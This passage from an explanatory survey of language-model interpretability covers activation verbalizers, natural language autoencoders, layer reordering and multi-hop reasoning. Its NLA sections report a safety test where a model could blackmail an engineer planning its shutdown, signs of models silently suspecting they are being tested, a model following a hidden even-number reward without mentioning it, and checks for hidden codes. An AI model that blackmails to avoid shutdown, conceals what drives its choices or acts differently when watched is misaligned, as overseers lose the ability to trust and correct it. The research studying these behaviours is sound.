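| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

So the scores on these facts are no evidence that the verbalizers convey anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations at one layer. An ordinary model that read only these imperfect reconstructions scored 42% to 82% on the six kinds of fact, compared with 41% to 84% for the trained verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from it, a shortcut known as text inversion. This fits Nikolaou and colleagues'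 finding that activations identify the prompt.

Ruling out the shortcut requires a target model that has learned something found in neither the text nor the verbalizer. Li and colleagues made up people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had no access to the biographies. When the attributes matched what the names suggested, the trained verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy on the country fell to 3%, and when they invented the attributes, its accuracy was zero on all six. The verbalizer had evidently been inferring the country from the names. On the shuffled data, the verbalizers' answers agreed better with the stereotypes than with what the target model had learned.

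They also tried the reverse, teaching the verbalizer about people unknown to the target model. It still gave the answers it had learned 12% to 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses could explain part of this, but a verbalizer that only described activations would have had no basis for naming these values.

The verbalizers may have failed because the activations didn't hold the facts in a readable form. In a related test with invented attributes, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations also got only 18% to 38% right. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained only a name, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model,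 so some of these facts must have come from the activations. Most of the oracles' answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the question-and-answer labels with a test that needs none: whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models based on the target:

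- The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z.
- The activation reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector AR(z). It is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, followed by a learned linear map plus a constant.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². This is the principle of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of feature strengths. The score is again the fraction of variance explained:

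FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − AR(z)‖² / average of ‖h − h_mean‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scaled all activations to length 1. If the mean of the scaled activations has length 0.8, the denominator of the FVE is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and an FVE of 0.7 means an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108.

Without further training, a copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation as an embedding, so training begins with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and summarizes the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activation, and the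 researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then improves both models together. In each step:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector.
3. Each description earns a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that beat the others for the same activation.
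4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step towards the original activations, using the same descriptions.

Suppose four descriptions of one activation have squared errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.20, so training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. The reward applies to the whole description, so any false sentence in the last one becomes more likely too.

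The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. A further penalty therefore keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries. With the warm start and this penalty, FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by about the same amount.

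Anyone can try NLAs for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin (2026) explain in the site's introduction, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, that these NLAs write three paragraphs, two about the wider context and the last about the token itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of FVE. A later section covers natural language transcoders, which adapt the idea to connections between layers.

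The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA can also turn an edited description back into an activation, which lets researchers intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break after "grab it" already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

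To test this, they rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original) and h_new = h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

For example, suppose the two reconstructions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so Δ = (0.2, −0.2). If h = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, the push has length 2.5 and h_new is about (4.77, 2.23). The reconstructions differ by only about 28% of their length, but the push is half as long as the activation, because the edit determines only the direction of the push and the researchers choose its length by setting α.

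With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fewer than 80% of the completions ended in either word, because some were incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated the overall success rate at roughly 50%. When they replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

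Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", steering might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the system prompt and steered with the difference. Odd answers were much more common than when steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

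Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief on which the model based its choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the state influences the choice but not that it has to be a belief. The push might work like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt, and a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond in the same way. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

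In two other case studies, the NLA's descriptions suggested an explanation that researchers could check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. These references made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. In the other case study, Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph (explained in a later section) supported this account.

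### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, an odd choice of word or the order of the paragraphs might carry information that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by altering descriptions in ways that preserve their meaning and measuring the FVE again. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Shortening each description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions reduced the FVE substantially, but these changes also remove content.

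This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it does not rule out codes that depend on meaning. If a verbalizer wrote "cats" whenever the text was about dogs, and vice versa, the reconstructor would soon learn to swap them back. The descriptions of both animals would be false, yet the reconstructor could recover the activation just as well from a French translation.

Copying the input is another way to get a high score without describing what the model is doing with it. NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input. They can't consist entirely of quotes, because the training texts are longer than the 500 or so tokens available, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think more intense training could make copying more common.

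### False claims about the text

Readers can check many of the claims in NLA descriptions against the text, and some are false. The description of the carrot couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims and judge them. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

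The researchers also deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Repetition was more useful for judging claims, because those that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

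The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although training should gradually remove them if true claims help reconstruction more. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor was responding to the wording of claims, not their truth. A claim helps if its wording moves the reconstruction closer to the right vector, and a nearly correct claim helps more than an irrelevant one. True claims then help most because they tend to be the closest.

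All these results concern claims about the text. Readers can easily catch a false quotation by comparing it with the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was planning or suspecting this way.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

The most consequential use of NLAs so far involves claims of that kind. Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves as it would in real use, but recent models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test. They may also represent this without writing it. One test gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

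No one can observe whether the model believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that ought to affect such a belief, and checked whether the NLA's output changed with them. For each conversation, they generated descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the conversation as aware if a grader flagged any one of them. They made three comparisons:

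- **Tests and real use.** The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. On real coding sessions, the grader flagged 2 of 50, and both turned out to be about designing tests.
- **Steering.** Pushing activations towards the direction for "this is a test" raised the rate in all six tests they tried, and pushing away from it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

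Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. These rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. With 50 tokens, nearly 5% of conversations (1 − 0.999^50) would count as aware even if the grader wrongly flagged only one description in a thousand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, fewer conversations were flagged using the NLA than using the model's own remarks, because these remarks took up only a small part of very long responses.

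The comparisons show that the NLA responds to something that distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief. A state that recorded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. Some of the examples the grader counted as aware support this objection. One noted that a task matched the format of SWE-bench, which a verbalizer could infer from the text alone.

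Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate in reply that because a verbalizer receives a single activation rather than the whole conversation, it should have a harder time drawing conclusions that the model hadn't drawn. They also prefer NLAs to asking the model whether it is being tested, because the model might answer dishonestly or notice clues it had missed at the time. They acknowledge that a linear probe might also avoid both problems.

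### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld's general objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half of this description, in which case removing the second half would not change the score. Replacing the second half with a false claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score either, as long as the new wording did not move the reconstruction far. An intervention could tell these versions apart because they predict different effects on the output.

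An earlier result from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, suggested the same. The method's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than his verbalizer did.

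The warm start offers a way to test how far reconstruction and truth can diverge. Researchers working with Qwen 2.5 7B trained one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. They then had a stronger model judge how many of the claims in each NLA's descriptions were true of the text:

| Warm-start summaries | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
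|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning improved the first NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less accurate.

Part of the reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the summaries' final paragraphs, which are about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have been informative, as in the example of cats and dogs, because what Claude made up depended on the text.

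NLAs do not keep everything in the summaries, however. In another run, every summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping reconstruction. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the wording of every summary, the share of descriptions mentioning Carthage still fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200.

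These experiments used a small, fairly old model and little training data. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was correct much more often, in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either NLA for the small model, so users can't rely on FVE to decide which NLA to believe.

### The developers' replies and improvements

Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes rather than literally, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. An activation oracle asked whether the user seems Russian could get the idea from the question, whereas the NLA mentioned Russian unprompted. The researchers also found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in their own runs,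 which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation, though true claims clearly declined in the smaller Qwen model.

Šekrst and Geld agree that independent confirmation is the right standard, but point out that it is hardest to get where people most want to use the tool. Researchers could check the Russian replies against training data, but there may be nothing to check a commercial model's hidden goal against. The artificial audits discussed in a later section don't have this problem, because researchers planted the goal themselves.

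In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model represents but doesn't report. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from that text, and asked for a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay author's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions, the model did better with the descriptions. So NLAs can convey more than the model will state when given the text. This is a weaker result than showing that NLAs convey privileged information in the strict sense. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text, and the verbalizer could have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

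They also tested whether descriptions reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge used the NLA's text to decide whether the mark had caused the error. They determined the correct verdict by asking the question again without the mark. None of the improvements they tried raised performance on this test, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

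Changing the method reduced some problems. Reading 28 layers at once instead of one made the NLA better at finding secret words that were clearer in early layers. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which another language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. This substantially improved accuracy and did little other harm, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that the judging model can check against the text, so it doesn't directly encourage accuracy about plans or suspicions.

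Longer training did not reliably help either. The NLA got better at first, then worse, at revealing a book's period or naming a plausible technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem, while its reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details more useful for rebuilding the activation replaced details useful to a reader.

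## Does the order of the layers match an order of reasoning steps?

The methods so far describe one layer at a time. Their readings, put in order of depth, can be treated as a sequence of reasoning steps, such as identifying the animal and then its number of legs, only if later layers depend on steps that earlier layers have completed. A transformer's layers don't have to work that way. Because they all add to the same residual stream, each could slightly improve a rough guess without depending on a step completed by another layer.

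### Deleting and swapping layers

One way to find out is to change the order and see what breaks. Suppose two neighbouring layers add f and g to the stream h. The normal order and the swapped order give

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) and h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If neither layer reads what the other writes, both expressions reduce to h + f(h) + g(h), and the swap changes nothing. But suppose f writes "spider" into the stream, and g writes "eight" only if "spider" is already there. After the swap, g runs before f, so it never writes "eight".

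In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) swapped neighbouring layers or deleted single layers in language models without retraining them. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token in ordinary text. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. But either change was catastrophic at the first layer in every model, and swapping the last two layers was nearly as bad in some models.

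Swapping neighbouring layers is a mild test, however, because it reverses one pair and leaves every other pair in order. A process that completes one step at layer 9 and the next at layer 16 would still work after almost any such swap. Also, most words in ordinary text probably don't take several steps to predict.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went further and rearranged whole blocks of middle layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and in BERT. From most to least harmful, their changes were:

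1. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre one.
2. Skipping the middle layers.
3. Running them in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs.
4. Running them in reverse order.
5. Running them in random order.
6. Running them in parallel three times, feeding the average back in each time.

Apart from the first change, performance declined gradually as the block grew. Running the layers in the wrong order still worked better than skipping them, so they could evidently use input from layers they had never followed in training. Because the copies failed, Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do different jobs. That may be true, but they also found that repeating one layer pushes the activations away from anything the later layers can use, which could explain the failure by itself.

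Order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. The parallel version of the model failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though it performed adequately on other tests. In one example it set up the right multiplications for a shopping bill but calculated 42 times 3 as 142. Long answers may explain part of the steep decline, since a model that gets 99% of tokens right completes a 100-token solution without error only 37% of the time. But scores also fell steeply on ARC, a set of science questions that are multiple-choice and so don't require long answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some order-dependent reasoning takes place within a single pass through the layers. The amount varies between models, and reordering the layers reduced Pythia 6.9B's performance more than that of Llama 2 or Mistral.

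### Four stages

The first and last layers are clearly special, and Lad and colleagues propose that the computation between input and output has four stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Their attention goes mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, and one early attention head in Pythia 2.8B joins the pieces of long words.
2. Feature engineering: the model works out properties of what it has read. A probe that tests whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences improves up to the middle layers and then gets worse.
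3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common. They are most frequent at about 85% of the model's depth.
4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber them, and the model's prediction becomes more confident.

In "ensembling", many neurons contribute to the prediction of the next token. When Lad and colleagues tried to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", a probe on a group of these neurons did better than a probe on any single one. Overlap between the neurons' contributions would also explain why removing a layer harms the model's predictions so little.

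The evidence for the boundary between the second and third stages is weaker, because it relies partly on the logit lens showing no confident prediction in the first half of the model. As an earlier section explained, the logit lens can miss concepts that the Jacobian lens finds in earlier layers. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate. They note that stages can overlap within one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

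Even if the stages are correct, they describe the kind of work that layers do at a given depth, whatever the text is about, rather than steps in an argument. Saying that the model built features and then turned them into a prediction doesn't explain a particular answer, because it is true of every answer.

### Why the middle layers are often the most useful

The stages fit a pattern from the section on probes, where most lie detectors worked best at a middle layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts, using its activations as a numerical summary of the text. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for transformers and for Mamba, a language model with a different design. Choosing the best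 of many layers after seeing the scores makes small gains look more reliable than they are, but that can't fully explain a gain as large as 16%.

Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers strike a balance between keeping information and discarding noise. They measure how widely a layer spreads its activations with an entropy,

S = −Σ p_i·log p_i

where p_i is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. Raising e to the power S gives the effective number of directions in use. Four directions with equal shares give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. In models trained to predict the next token, this number drops sharply in the middle layers, whereas in BERT it changes less.

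What the network was trained to do matters too. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet, the last layer was the best place to read the label because the network had been trained to predict the same labels from that layer. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites studies in which middle layers were better than the last layer for classifying images when the network had been trained to colour in photographs, and it cites similar results for video models. The final layers of a language model are specialised for predicting the next token, which makes them less useful for other tasks.

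None of this evidence shows whether the layers carry out separate steps or gradually refine the same features. Accuracy that rises towards the middle layers could result from either. Telling them apart requires a task in which the network has to compute one particular fact before another.

### Questions that take two steps

The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" has an unstated intermediate answer, John Lennon, and a final answer, Yoko Ono. If a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, any intermediate step must take place inside its layers.

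However, it might skip that step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may have seen the first item and the final answer together in training, so they exclude questions where this could have happened. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) takes a stricter approach, training models on invented facts. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. No training text could have linked the two ends of such a chain, so hidden two-step reasoning does exist.

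Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning. In tests by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. If Gemini made each link between facts correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 36% of the three-step questions right, since those have two links. This is close to the actual figure. A chain of steps would produce this pattern, but we can't tell from the answers alone which layers carried out which steps.

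Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked inside the layers. They built 82,020 two-step questions and removed those that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes, the untrained verbalizer from the last section, to find the first layer at which each name became readable. The table shows the average layer for questions the models answered correctly, with the Lennon example standing for all of them:

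| Model | Number of layers | "Lennon" readable at "Imagine" | "Lennon" readable at "is" | "Ono" readable at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the intermediate fact appears at the end of its own phrase before the answer appears at the end of the prompt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order, in which evidence for the intermediate fact is strong by layer 5 and the probability of the final answer rises after that.

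In the last two columns, however, three of the six models show the answer at the final token earlier, on average, than the intermediate fact. Applying a lens only to that token would therefore suggest that these models found Ono before Lennon. The averages also cover only the cases where the name could be read at all. For Lennon at "Imagine", that was 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions, even counting success at any insertion layer.

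### When the first step comes too late

Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. They propose that the model sometimes identifies Lennon so late that the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed to find his wife. A transformer can't go back to an earlier layer.

The clearest case is Llama 3 8B. When it answered correctly, Lennon became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the researchers first detected important information moving to the final token at layer 10.2. When it failed, Lennon appeared at layer 11.9 but information moved at layer 7.5, apparently before the first step was complete. The evidence from the other models is weaker. In two of the six, the intermediate fact appeared slightly earlier in the failures. The figures for the movement of information also aren't quite comparable between correct and failed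 answers, because one detection method, blocking attention between the two positions, used different criteria. For correct answers, the block had to make the answer wrong, but for failures any change in the output counted.

An intervention called back-patching gives stronger evidence. The researchers took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue, so the activation went through some layers a second time. Depending on the model and position, 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed had at least one pair of layers for which this produced the right answer.

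Those figures show how often a repair exists, but they don't measure how often someone could find it. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some repairs may have worked by chance. Still, the successful pairs followed a pattern. Repairs at the end of the first phrase worked best with activations from the lower layers, where the model identifies the intermediate fact, while repairs at the final token worked best with activations from the upper layers.

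### Longer chains

Two-step questions may make the computation look more orderly than it is. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J, on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate fact became readable at the question's subject later, at layer 5.6. At the last token, the order was completely reversed, with the first, second and third intermediate facts appearing at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1.

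In Liu and colleagues' explanation, shallow layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and attention in deeper layers then selects the relevant one. The researchers compare the early answer to an intuition.

GPT-J also reversed the order at the last token, but its final answer appeared at layer 9.5, well after the first intermediate fact at 5.4, and it had answered only 42 four-step questions correctly. Patchscopes may also make answers seem to appear too early, because it runs the activation through more layers after inserting it into another prompt. If an activation from layer 4 holds only part of what the model needs, those layers might compute the rest. This could also have affected the early readings in Biran and colleagues' table.

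Liu and colleagues also damaged activations to see which ones the answer depended on. In GPT-J, damaging shallow layers at the last tokens harmed the answer more than damaging activations at the subject. In Llama 3, which had the clearer reversal, damage at the subject was much more harmful. So Llama 3's early answer may contribute little to the final output, which may still depend mostly on facts retrieved at the subject.

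### The right answer early, the wrong one late

A correct answer can also disappear in the later layers. Datta and colleagues, whose probes found correct letter counts inside models that answered wrongly, also traced what happens near the output in two small models. Qwen 2.5 3B almost always answers "1", whatever the word. Its last two layers move about 21 percentage points of probability away from the correct count: 4 through the second-to-last MLP, 9 through the last attention module and 8 through the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, which spreads its answers almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3, the last MLP produces nearly all of the effect, moving about 7.5 points away from the correct count. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

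Datta and colleagues call these components a negative circuit that suppresses the right answer. They measure the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one, averaged over about 100 questions the model got wrong. Because the model got these questions wrong, the gap has to be positive at the output. It will also grow whenever the final layers make the prediction more confident, as Lad and colleagues say they usually do in the fourth stage. The result therefore shows where the wrong answer overtakes the correct one, but the final layers could produce it by raising the probability of whichever answer is already ahead, without any component that specifically suppresses correct counts.

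The model also did not necessarily compute the right answer and then replace it, since the probe may have done some of the counting. Patching individual attention heads revealed none that specialised in carrying the count to the final token. The signal seems to arrive there too weak and fragmented to override a default answer.

### What models do with more layers

If layers perform successive steps, a deeper model should have room for more steps. Sun and colleagues skipped the same proportion of middle layers in Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers, and performance declined similarly in all three, so the deeper models don't seem to have many unused layers. But this doesn't show whether the extra layers add new steps or split the same steps into smaller ones.

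The table of two-step questions suggests the second. Llama 3 8B identifies the intermediate fact at 28% of its depth and the answer at 42%, while the 70B model does so at 34% and 38%. If the larger model had completed each step in as few layers as the smaller one, it would have had the answer by about layer 14 and used the rest for something else, but it took until layer 31. This is only one comparison, and the two models also differ in width, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of newer and larger models.

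Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening blocks, four blocks that it runs in a loop, and two closing blocks. Sixteen loops make it 68 blocks deep without adding parameters, and more loops might let it reason for longer before producing each word. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for that reasoning in arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a step-by-step calculation should produce 6 before 7.

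Lu and colleagues found little sign that the order of Huginn's layers matches the order of reasoning steps. On 67 sums that Huginn got right, the intermediate and final results both rose in the logit lens's ranking during the first few loops, with the final result usually ahead. The two swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples, which the paper doesn't explain. The baseline was the word "the", which wouldn't be the answer to a sum. An unrelated digit would have been a better baseline, because a model that was only predicting some digit would also rank both results higher.

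The readings also depended on which block they followed. After the fourth looping block, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", but passing the same activation through Huginn's two closing blocks gave digits. After the first looping block, the results were reversed. A plot of one lens across all 68 blocks therefore swings up and down even if the underlying computation doesn't.

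Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its steps, it solved 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Extra loops clearly don't replace written steps in this model, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden steps may still exist in a form the lenses can't detect.

### Steps or refinement

The evidence for distinct steps comes from interventions whose effects depend on depth. In Claude, swapping the intermediate animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number of legs, as the section on lenses described. Back-patching can make a fact usable when it first appeared in too late a layer. Rearranging layers does the most harm on tasks that need reasoning. These results would be unexpected if the model only refined a single guess, since it would then matter little at which layer a given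 piece of information appeared.

The case for refinement, which researchers call iterative inference, starts from the residual stream. Training favours any addition to the stream that improves the final prediction, so later layers can correct or repeat the work of earlier ones. This explains why a model can still work with a middle layer removed or neighbouring layers swapped, and why right and wrong answers coexist until the end. It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' early answers, which would be first drafts that later layers reinforce or override.

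The two accounts are compatible because one step can take several layers of gradual work. Refinement seems to better describe routine text prediction, which is most of what Lad and colleagues tested, but steps better describe how models answer at least some questions that combine facts. None of these experiments supports the simpler idea that each layer completes one step.

If the model works in steps, an explanation in layer order such as "it identified Lennon and then Ono" means that the second result depended on the first. Replacing Lennon with another musician should then change the answer, but only if the replacement is made below the layer where the model has finished using him. If the model is refining a guess, Lennon may be just one of many associations that came up along the way, and a better explanation would list how much each layer raised or lowered the score for Ono.

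Researchers can test this for a single decision by replacing the intermediate fact at each layer in turn, at the token where it is stored, and noting the last layer where the replacement still changes the output. They can then do the same for the answer at the final token. If replacing the fact stops working at a much earlier layer than replacing the answer, the model used the fact first. Otherwise, the order in which a lens or verbalizer revealed them is not evidence of an order of reasoning.

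## Passing a decision's relevance back through the layers

In the experiments in the last section, researchers changed a layer and observed the effect on the network's answer. They can also work backward from the answer, dividing its score among the units of the last intermediate layer, then dividing those shares among the units of the layer below, and so on down to the input. The best-known method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and others introduced in 2015 for image classifiers. It requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

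### Dividing up a score

LRP calls each unit's share of the score its relevance, and computes it as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and save every activation.
2. Give the chosen output a relevance equal to its score, and every other output a relevance of zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed.
4. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives, and repeat step 3 one layer further down until reaching the input.

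In symbols, the relevance of a unit i is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj)·R_j

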